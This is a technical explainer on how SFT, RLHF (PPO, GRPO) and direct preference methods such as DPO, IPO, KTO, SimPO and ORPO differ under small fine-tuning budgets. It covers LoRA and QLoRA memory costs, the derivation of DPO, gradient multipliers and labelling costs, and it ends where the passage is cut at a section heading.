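# How the choice of alignment method changes a language model when the fine-tuning budget is small

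## Alignment fine-tuning and the budgets that limit it

Alignment fine-tuning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Several procedures can do this with the same preference data, but their costs are quite different.

Suppose that two teams have the same preference data, the same starting model and one graphics card each, but one uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) and the other uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect the same model from both, because it derives DPO from the objective that RLHF optimises. But the derivation does not cover learning rates, training only a small fraction of the weights, or stopping after the two or three runs that a single card allows. If the two models differ,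 any of these factors could be the cause, as could the method.

### From raw text to preference pairs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes a response by picking one token at a time. Pretraining sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, by training it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Meta pretrained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*).

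A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had RLHF and other later training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

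Instruction tuning produces much of that change. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses token by token, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Instruction tuning refers to the purpose of this training and SFT to the procedure, which a team can also apply to the preferred responses in a preference dataset. SFT is therefore both the usual preparation for DPO or RLHF and a lower-budget alternative to them.

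Preference data consist of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests an apology, a reasonable explanation and a new deadline. The rejected one advises the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it.

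Many alignment experiments draw on HH-RLHF, a dataset that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers held conversations with language models and chose between two responses at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better response, while those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* response, so the harmlessness conversations get worse as they go on. Bai and colleagues chose this design to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but warned that it is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

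### What SFT, RLHF and DPO do with the data

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. RLHF and DPO also use a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, and discourage the policy from drifting away from it.

SFT raises the probability of the given response token by token and does not use the rejected response. RLHF and DPO work on whole responses, and as Lambert points out, they also give the model negative feedback, i.e. examples of what to avoid.

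In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the classic form of RLHF, which they used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first ran SFT on demonstrations by hired labellers. They then collected rankings of model outputs and trained a reward model, a separate model that scores responses, to predict the labellers' preferences. Finally, the policy generated responses to further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores. A penalty for diverging from the reference model, with strength β (beta), keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

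That last step used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which typically also trains a value network to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a later algorithm, drops the value network. Instead, it samples several responses to the same prompt from the policy and compares their rewards.

DPO skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs, treating the task as classifying which of two responses the human chose. Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. The policy generates no responses during training. DPO still has a score, the implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The subtitle of Rafailov and colleagues' paper, "Your Language Model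 is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this implicit reward.

DPO and related methods such as IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO learn from preference data without a separate reward model, and are commonly called direct alignment methods. The β in SimPO is easily confused with the β in DPO. SimPO has no reference model, so its β only scales the reward, and a β of 2 in SimPO can't be compared with a β of 0.1 in DPO.

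RLHF in this classic form is on-policy, meaning that it trains on responses the current model has just written. Standard DPO is offline and uses a fixed set of responses collected beforehand. This makes coverage important, meaning the extent to which the data include the responses the trained model might produce. If every preference pair contains only short paragraphs and the model starts to write long essays, the data provide no direct evidence of whether those essays are good.

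### Training a small set of added weights

Full fine-tuning trains all of a model's weights, which for most models of interest takes more memory than a single GPU has. The usual workaround is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, call it the standard approach for fine-tuning large models.

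Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA keeps W frozen and replaces it in the computation by

W + (α/r)BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and training changes only these two matrices, which together are usually called an adapter. The rank r is far smaller than d or k, and the constant α scales the update. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so the product BA is zero and the adapter has no effect on the model when training begins. After training, a developer can add the update to W, and the finished model runs as fast as the original.

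A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models with 7 or 8 billion weights, holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 1/128 of the full matrix, about 0.8%. The count is proportional to the rank, so rank 64 means 524,288 trained weights, about 3%.

Rank 16 is a realistic choice. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses it with α = 32 for DPO, PPO, GRPO and SimPO, on the four attention matrices of each layer (which the model uses to relate tokens to each other). Not all comparisons use the same adapter for every method. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) compares SFT with DPO on 7-billion-parameter models, using rank 64 and α = 16 for SFT but rank 16 and α = 32 for DPO. The SFT runs therefore train four times as many weights,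 and the factor α/r is 1/4 for SFT and 2 for DPO. Hu and colleagues note that changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate (the size of each training step). The learning rate was four times higher for SFT, which offsets part of the gap in α/r, but the two sets of models still differ in adapter as well as in method.

QLoRA (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduces the memory that the frozen weights occupy by storing them in about four bits each instead of the usual 16. Four bits allow only 16 distinct values, which Dettmers and colleagues space to suit the bell-shaped distribution that pretrained weights usually follow. Each time the computation needs a matrix, the software converts it back to 16 bits, multiplies, and adds the contribution of the adapter, which stays in 16 bits throughout. QLoRA also compresses the scaling constants used in the conversion and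 moves part of the training state to the computer's main memory when the GPU runs out of room. Dettmers and colleagues used these techniques to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48 GB GPU.

### Four things that can run short

"Limited fine-tuning" can mean a shortage of memory on the accelerator (the graphics card or similar chip that does the training), compute time, labelled data or trial runs. A technique that eases one of these shortages may do little for the others.

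A fine-tuning run can start only if it fits in the graphics card's memory. *A Deep Dive* ran all its experiments on a single 40 GB Nvidia A100, a data-centre card. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) used the same card for existing methods such as DPO, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and a 24 GB consumer card for its own method, which needs less memory. In this literature, "one graphics card" mostly means a card with between 24 and 40 GB of memory.

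LoRA reduces training time much less than it reduces memory. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory to roughly a third of what full fine-tuning took, but measured a speedup of only 25%, because the whole frozen model still has to process every token. Training time also varies between alignment methods at the same adapter size. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) reports that, with rank 16 throughout, three passes through the training data took about 11.0 hours for SFT and 32.6 for DPO on one H100 (a newer Nvidia card), while GRPO ran on four of those cards.

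Human-labelled data can cost far more than the training that uses it. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for SFT, 33,000 with ranked responses for the reward model, and 31,000 without human labels for reinforcement learning. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, put human annotation at $0.50 to $1.00 per example. They estimate that training compute costs between $0.00002 per example, for SFT on a 1-billion-parameter model, and $0.0003, for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. At those prices, 10,000 human-labelled pairs cost $5,000 to $10,000, and a DPO run on them costs about $3. If another language model labels the pairs at around $0.001 each, the labels cost about $10, which is much closer to the cost of the run.

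People often forget to budget for trial runs. Every method has settings to choose (the learning rate, β, the number of steps, the rank), and good values for one method may not suit another. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* uses the same adapter for all four of its methods, but its learning rate is six times as high for PPO as for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as needing no significant tuning, which, if true, would reduce the number of trial runs. Even for ordinary full fine-tuning, Dettmers and colleagues found the default settings under-tuned and had to search over learning rates and batch sizes to get a fair baseline. Wang and colleagues point out that changing how a team divides its labels between SFT and the later stage typically means retraining from scratch or rerunning everything downstream.

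Measuring the effect of chance also takes extra runs. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples, and repeating a run with different seeds shows how much the outcome varies by luck. *A Deep Dive* used five seeds per experiment, and *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* averaged three runs. A modest search over four learning rates and three values of β, with three seeds each, takes 36 runs. At 32.6 hours per run, DPO alone would occupy one GPU for 49 days. If a team's budget allows only one run for each of two methods, it can't tell whether a difference between the resulting models comes from the method, the settings or the seed.

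### What "aligned" means in an experiment

Ouyang and colleagues wanted models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but they said the training captured the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not human values in any broader sense. Experiments that compare methods need an even narrower definition of alignment, and they use several measures that are not interchangeable.

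The most common measure is the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the tested model's response to another response. The judge may be a person but is often another language model. Dettmers and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human judges largely agreed on how models rank, with some cases of strong disagreement.

Harmlessness scores come from judge models or classifiers. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a judge model labels each response as harmful or not, with instructions to consider whether it is offensive, helps with something dangerous or illegal, or gives sensitive advice carelessly. *A Deep Dive* scores responses to 1,000 severe prompts with a toxicity classifier, and also counts how many of 200 harmful questions do not get a harmful answer.

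Refusals need to be counted separately, because a model can get a perfect harmlessness score by refusing to answer anything. This is a practical risk because, as *A Deep Dive* notes, many of the "harmless" responses in HH-RLHF are refusals.

Expressed stance, a less familiar measure, records which way a model leans on a topic, with no correct answer to score against. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measure it in *Value Drifts* by asking a model 550 questions across 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and sampling five responses to each. GPT-4o then estimates the probability that a response supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic, and the researchers average these probabilities over the topic's questions to represent the model's value on it. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

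Finally, task accuracy shows whether the model can still do other things. A standard test is MMLU, a set of questions from 57 subjects. Alignment training can reduce performance on such tasks, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax".

A method can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. Dettmers and colleagues found that a strong MMLU result does not imply a strong result on a chatbot benchmark, or vice versa. Helpfulness and harmlessness can directly conflict. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models mainly to judge one of the two, those models did much worse than chance at judging the other.

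## How each method turns preferences into weight updates

SFT, RLHF and DPO all change a model's weights by gradient descent. Training software computes a loss, a number that falls as the model improves by the method's own standard, and moves every trainable weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. The three losses differ, but every update combines directions that each make a particular response more probable. Each method computes this direction for some responses, multiplies it by a positive number to make the response more likely or a negative number to make it less likely, and adds up the results. The methods can therefore be compared by which responses they use and what multipliers they apply.

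In this section, x is a prompt, y is a response, and y_w and y_l are the chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair (w for winner, l for loser). The policy, with weights θ, gives y the probability π_θ(y|x), and the reference model gives it π_ref(y|x). A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. These are negative, so longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities. All logarithms are natural. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient ∇log π_θ(y|x) raises the log-probability of y fastest.

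### Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response

For one preference pair, the SFT loss is

L_SFT = −log π_θ(y_w|x)

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, applied to the chosen responses instead of raw text. The gradient for each chosen response has a multiplier of 1 at every step, and the rejected responses are not used.

In SFT, a token that the policy predicts with probability 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss, while a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Low-probability tokens therefore produce the largest updates, even when they are unrelated to why a person preferred the response. An unusual greeting can produce as large an update as the sentence that made the answer better. *Group Contrastive Policy Optimization* (2025) points to a related limitation, that SFT doesn't explicitly contrast the given response with the current policy's errors.

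The SFT loss also has no reference model, so only the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far training moves the policy.

### The Bradley-Terry reward model

RLHF first has to turn comparisons into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which every response has a reward r(x, y) and people prefer y_1 to y_2 with probability

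P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. In one derivation of the formula, described by Zeng and colleagues, a person perceives each response's reward plus random noise and picks whichever seems higher. If the noise is drawn independently for each response from a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the choice probabilities match the formula exactly.

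Developers often build the reward model from the SFT model by adding a layer that outputs a single number. They then train it with the loss

L_R = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point lower.

Only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt affect this loss. Adding 5 points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so the data can't determine the absolute level of the scores. Developers commonly shift the scores to average zero. The DPO derivation also relies on the fact that adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences.

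### The RLHF objective and PPO's training loop

With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here E means the average over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over those responses. It is zero when the policy and the reference model are identical, and it grows as the policy assigns more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model.

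In practice, the standard approach is to subtract the penalty from each response's reward:

r(x, y) − β[log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

Suppose a response scores 2.0 and has log-probability −50 under the policy and −60 under the reference model. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, so the net reward is 1.0. Doubling β to 0.2 reduces the net reward to zero.

Ordinary gradient descent can't optimise the reward directly, because the model writes a response by choosing discrete tokens, and the reward can't be differentiated through those choices. PPO uses reinforcement learning instead. It samples responses from the current policy, scores them, estimates how much better or worse each one was than expected, and makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

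The advantage is how much better a response scores than expected. In its simplest form, it is the reward minus a baseline, which PPO gets from its value network. Suppose every response to a prompt scores between 7 and 9. If the raw scores were the multipliers, the update would push up the probability of every response, and only small differences between large numbers would distinguish the better responses from the worse ones. With a baseline of 8, the update pushes down the probability of responses that scored below 8. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the update on average, but it makes it much less noisy.

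PPO can use each batch of responses for more than one update, and the policy moves away from the version that wrote them. To keep this under control, PPO tracks a ratio ρ for every token, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. For a response of |y| tokens, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, write the objective as

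(1/|y|) Σ_t min(A_t ρ_t, A_t clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε))

where A_t is the advantage at token t and clip holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Take ε = 0.2 and a token that had probability 0.30 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops improving once the probability reaches 0.36, so the token has no further effect on the weights until the next batch. If its advantage is negative, the same thing happens at 0.24. At the first update on a fresh batch every ratio is 1 and the clipping does nothing. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) assumes a ratio fixed at 1 for this reason, so that it can leave clipping out of its analysis.

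### GRPO's group-relative advantage

GRPO keeps PPO's sampling and clipping but works out the advantage from the group of responses to a prompt. Response i gets

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. Every token in the response receives the same advantage.

If four responses score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.61, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Multiplying all four rewards by ten would leave the advantages unchanged. GRPO therefore updates the model about as strongly for a group whose rewards are nearly equal as for a group with large differences, provided the relative spacing of the rewards is the same. If the rewards are exactly equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

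GRPO also differs in making the KL penalty a separate term in the objective instead of subtracting it from the reward (*AMIR-GRPO*, 2026). If developers set the strength of that term to zero, the policy no longer optimises the penalised objective above.

### Deriving DPO from the RLHF objective

Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result, that the RLHF objective has an exact solution that one can write down. For a single prompt, the objective is the average, over responses from a policy π, of r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of

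log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), this equals

log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The denominator is the reference probability, scaled up for responses with high rewards. It isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1 over all responses, but dividing by its sum fixes that. The sum is called the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

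Now define

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π⋆) − log Z(x). The policy does not affect Z(x), and the KL divergence has its minimum, zero, only when π = π⋆, so π⋆ is the optimal policy.

A toy case with three possible responses makes this concrete:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 | β × log-ratio at β = 1 |
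| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 | −0.77 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.23 |

At β = 1 the best policy still makes B more likely than C, because the reference model assigns C a low probability. At β = 0.5 the penalty is weaker, and C becomes the most likely.

For a real language model nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible response. Zeng and colleagues give the Llama 3 vocabulary as 128,000 tokens, which makes about 10^204 possible responses of 40 tokens alone. The trick in DPO is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

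r(x, y) = β log[π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last column of the table contains the first term on the right. Its values are 1 apart, like the rewards, but each is lower than its reward by 0.77, which is log Z(x). You can therefore recover the rewards from the optimal policy and the reference model, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt.

The Bradley-Terry model ignores exactly that kind of constant. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so when one subtracts their rewards, β log Z(x) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels:

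P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log[π⋆(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π⋆(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

Every term on the right is now a probability that a language model can compute. The last step is to put the trainable policy π_θ in place of π⋆ and choose the weights that make the observed human choices most likely. Writing h_w and h_l for the log-ratios log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] of the chosen and rejected responses, the DPO loss is

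L_DPO = −log σ(β(h_w − h_l))

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward βh in place of r. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses under the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry.

### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

The derivation loses no generality in the choice of reward function. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a prompt-specific constant predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. They also prove that every reward function can be written, up to such a constant, as β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. But DPO and RLHF lead to the same model only under several further conditions.

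People's choices have to follow the Bradley-Terry model for some reward function, which rules out cycles where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that human preferences contain such cycles and that different annotators want different things. For general preferences, DPO still has a unique optimum, but *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) finds that it usually has no closed form, unlike IPO's.

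The reference model must give every response a probability above zero, β must be positive, and RLHF must use the same reference model and the same β. The policy must also be able to represent any distribution over responses. No neural network meets this last condition exactly, and a policy that can change only through a small adapter falls further short.

The data must be enough to settle the preference between any two responses, including ones that no one who built or labelled the dataset thought of. Ideally, according to Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model wrote the responses in the pairs. Public datasets usually contain another model's responses. When that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first run SFT on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference model, to bring it closer to the data.

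Finally, both procedures have to reach the optimum, which a small budget may not allow. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, whereas PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward throughout training. A DPO run that stops early is therefore not guaranteed to match any model that RLHF would have produced along the way.

### Reading DPO's gradient

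Let m = β(h_w − h_l) be the margin, i.e. the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The gradient of the DPO loss is

∇L_DPO = −βσ(−m) [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)]

Gradient descent moves against this, so each step raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one, both with the multiplier βσ(−m). At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, the margin is zero for every pair, and the multiplier is β/2. That is 0.05 at the default β of 0.1 in Rafailov and colleagues, and 0.25 at the β of 0.5 that they used for summarisation. As the policy learns a pair, the multiplier shrinks: at a margin of 2 it is 0.12β, and at 5 it is 0.007β. If the policy has the pair the wrong way round by 2, it is 0.88β. (An appendix to the paper prints the terms inside σ in the opposite order, which would put the most weight on pairs the policy already ranks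 correctly. The main text has them right.)

The shrinking multiplier matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a baseline that raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's without the multiplier. On Reddit posts, it produced summaries that repeated the word "when" dozens of times. A log-probability has no lower limit, so a method that keeps lowering it for rejected text at full strength can badly damage the model.

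### What IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO change

**IPO** replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

L_IPO = (h_w − h_l − 1/(2β))²

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the DPO and IPO losses as distances between the policy's implicit reward gap and a target gap. DPO's target is infinite, so its gradient weakens as the gap grows but never stops widening it. IPO has a finite target, and its gradient narrows the gap again if the policy overshoots. At β = 0.1, IPO's target for h_w − h_l is 5. Raheja and Pochhi write the loss as (β(h_w − h_l) − 1)², which puts the target at 10 for the same β, so a β copied between IPO implementations may set a different target if they use different forms of the loss.

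**KTO** drops the pairs. It needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each response, and Raheja and Pochhi give its loss in outline as

L_KTO = E_good[w(y) ℓ₊(y)] + E_bad[w(y) ℓ₋(y)]

where w(y) is a weight and ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are separate losses for good and bad responses. The two are asymmetric, following the finding in Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory that losses weigh more heavily on people than equal gains. KTO keeps the reference model.

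**SimPO** scores a response by its average log-probability per token:

L_SimPO = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ)

The sigmoid reaches its midpoint when the chosen response leads the rejected one by the target margin γ. SimPO has no reference model to subtract, so this lead doesn't start at zero, and a pair's first update depends on how probable each response is under the starting model.

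**ORPO** merges SFT and preference learning into one stage, also without a reference model:

L_ORPO = L_SFT(y_w) + λ L_OR(y_w, y_l)

L_OR, weighted by λ, compares the odds of the two responses, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). The SFT term keeps raising the probability of the chosen response even when the policy already gives it a much higher probability than the rejected one.

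### GRPO with two samples resembles DPO

*It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* (Wu et al.) considers rewards of 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, as in maths problems with checkable answers. If a fraction p of a group is correct, GRPO's advantages are √((1 − p)/p) for correct responses and −√(p/(1 − p)) for incorrect ones. The update is then the average gradient of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones, all multiplied by √(p(1 − p)). With one correct and one incorrect response, the advantages are +1 and −1, so GRPO raises the probability of the correct response and lowers that of the incorrect one, much as DPO does with a preference pair.

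*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the same contrast between correct and incorrect samples. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that with binary rewards and no clipping, the GRPO and DPO gradients use the same pairwise differences and differ only in their positive weights.

Wu and colleagues also compared groups of two with groups of 16 on maths, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. The smaller groups reached 98.1% of the larger groups' average performance with 12.5% of the sampled responses and 21% of the training time. This is good evidence that GRPO doesn't need a precise baseline, but weaker evidence about DPO, which they didn't train.

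The resemblance has limits. Wu and colleagues leave graded rewards, such as a reward model's scores, to future work. They also omit the KL term, while the reference model is central to DPO. DPO's positive weight shrinks as the margin grows, whereas two-sample GRPO always gives a mixed pair the same advantages. In GRPO, the frequency of mixed pairs changes with the policy's accuracy. If the policy answers a question correctly half the time, half of its pairs are mixed, but at 90% accuracy only 18% are.

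The largest difference between GRPO and DPO is the source of the responses, since GRPO samples new ones during training and DPO uses a fixed set. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, reports that a GRPO variant beat DPO by 8.9 points on school maths with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and takes this as partly contradicting the equivalence between the two methods. But the result doesn't refute the algebra behind that equivalence, because methods with the same gradient form can still produce very different models when they train on different text.

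### One preference pair under each method

For example, a chosen response might have 40 tokens and a log-probability of −60 under the starting model, while the rejected one has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −110. The chosen response is then more probable as a whole but less probable per token (an average log-probability of −1.5 against −1.1).

DPO compares both log-probabilities with the reference model's, which are the same −60 and −110 at the start, so the margin is zero and the multiplier is β/2. SimPO uses per-token averages, and with β = 2 and γ = 1 its starting margin is 2 × (−1.5) − 2 × (−1.1) − 1 = −1.8. Its sigmoid weight is σ(1.8) = 0.86, against 0.5 for DPO, so it treats the pair as badly misordered and applies a strong correction.

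Now suppose that training has moved the log-probabilities to −55 and −125. The multipliers on each response's gradient at the two points are:

| Method | Chosen, start | Rejected, start | Chosen, later | Rejected, later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| DPO (β = 0.1) | +0.050 | −0.050 | +0.012 | −0.012 |
| IPO (β = 0.1) | +10 | −10 | −30 | +30 |
| SimPO (β = 2, γ = 1) | +0.043 | −0.017 | +0.039 | −0.016 |
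| PPO, GRPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing sizes within a row is more informative than comparing them between rows, because each method has its own learning rate and common optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradients. At the later point, DPO's update has shrunk most of the way to zero, SimPO's is nearly as strong as it was initially, and IPO's would reverse direction because the margin has passed its target of 5. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities, so its margin would still be 2 if they were −65 and −135, with the chosen response less likely than at the start.

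DPO and SimPO also differ in how they handle response length. DPO applies its multiplier to every token, so at the start of training the token multipliers add up to 2 for the chosen response and 5 for the rejected one. SimPO divides its multiplier by length, so both totals are 1.7.

PPO and GRPO have zeros throughout because the preference pair trains only the reward model. The chance that the policy would generate the chosen response word for word is e^(−60), or about 1 in 10^26.

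## Memory, compute and labels each method needs

Alignment methods differ in compute mostly because of how many models they keep in GPU memory and whether the policy generates text during training. SFT trains one model on a fixed set of responses, while classic RLHF with PPO keeps four models running and generates its training text as it goes. DPO and RLHF need the same preference pairs, so labeling costs the same for both.

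### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

A frozen weight usually takes 2 bytes. Training it requires about 14 more: 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimiser. Li and colleagues give the total of 16 bytes per trained weight, or 16 GB per billion weights, as a rule of thumb. The actual figure varies, and the 1.2 TB they cite for fully fine-tuning GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, is only about 7 bytes per weight.

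A model with 7 billion parameters takes 112 GB of memory when trained and 14 GB when frozen. SFT needs one trained model. DPO adds a frozen reference model, for a total of 126 GB. GRPO also adds a frozen reward model, which brings the total to 140 GB if the reward model is the same size. PPO uses all of these and trains a value network as well. In the standard setup described in *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu et al., 2023), the value network starts as a copy of the reward model, so it adds another 112 GB, for a total of 252 GB.

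For LoRA, take rank 16 on the four attention matrices of each layer. A model with 32 layers and 4096 by 4096 matrices then has 32 × 4 × 131,072 = 16.8 million trained weights, which take 0.27 GB at 16 bytes each. QLoRA cuts the frozen weights from 14 GB to about 3.5 GB. The totals, in GB, are:

| Setup | SFT | DPO | GRPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 112 | 126 | 140 | 252 |
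| LoRA, separate models | 14.3 | 28.3 | 42.3 | 56.5 |
| LoRA, one shared base | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.6 |
| QLoRA, separate models | 3.8 | 7.3 | 10.8 | 14.5 |
| QLoRA, one shared base | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

PPO needs 140 GB more memory than SFT under full fine-tuning. With LoRA, it needs 42 GB more if its four models are separate and 0.3 GB more if they share a base.

### How the models share one frozen base

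A policy trained with LoRA differs from its reference model only by the adapter, so switching the adapter off gives the reference model's probabilities without a second copy of the weights. In PPO, Santacroce and colleagues do this with both the policy and the value network, which becomes the reward model when its adapter is off. They therefore keep two base models in memory instead of four, which reduces memory use by about 20%.

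To get down to one base, they first train a single model both to write responses and to score them, with a separate output layer for each job. PPO then adds one adapter for the policy and another for the value network. They call this Hydra-PPO. For Llama 7B, the models took 15.9 GB per GPU, against 53.2 GB for LoRA-based PPO with separate models, so both measurements are close to the table. (A team could also train the reward model as one more adapter on the frozen base, which is what the table assumes.)

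Sharing a model can affect response quality. Santacroce and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the methods' responses. On Llama 7B, Hydra-PPO had an average win rate of 55.5%, against 50.7% for PPO with separate models. On OPT 1.3B, Hydra-PPO had 52.3%, against 56.6% for separate models. The researchers suspect that a small model has less capacity to do both jobs. Putting the policy and the value network on a single adapter was worse than using separate models at both sizes, and the researchers needed several attempts to find settings that worked at all.

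Sharing is simpler for DPO because there is no reward model or value network. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used open-source library for this kind of training, describes how its DPO trainer unloads the adapter to get the reference model. If the earlier SFT stage also used LoRA, unloading every adapter gives the original base model, so DPO measures drift from that model instead of the SFT model. The documentation's solution is to merge the SFT adapter into the base first and add a new adapter on top. Loading two full copies of the model also works, but Hugging Face calls it very inefficient.

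DPO can also run without keeping a reference model in memory. Its loss needs only that model's log-probabilities for a fixed set of responses. Mintlify's *dpo trainer*, a copy of the TRL documentation, describes a setting that computes these numbers once and then discards the reference model. For 10,000 pairs, this stores 20,000 numbers, or about 80 kilobytes. Discarding the model saves little memory with LoRA, but 14 GB in full fine-tuning. PPO and GRPO can't do this because they generate their responses during training.

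### Activations and the generation cache

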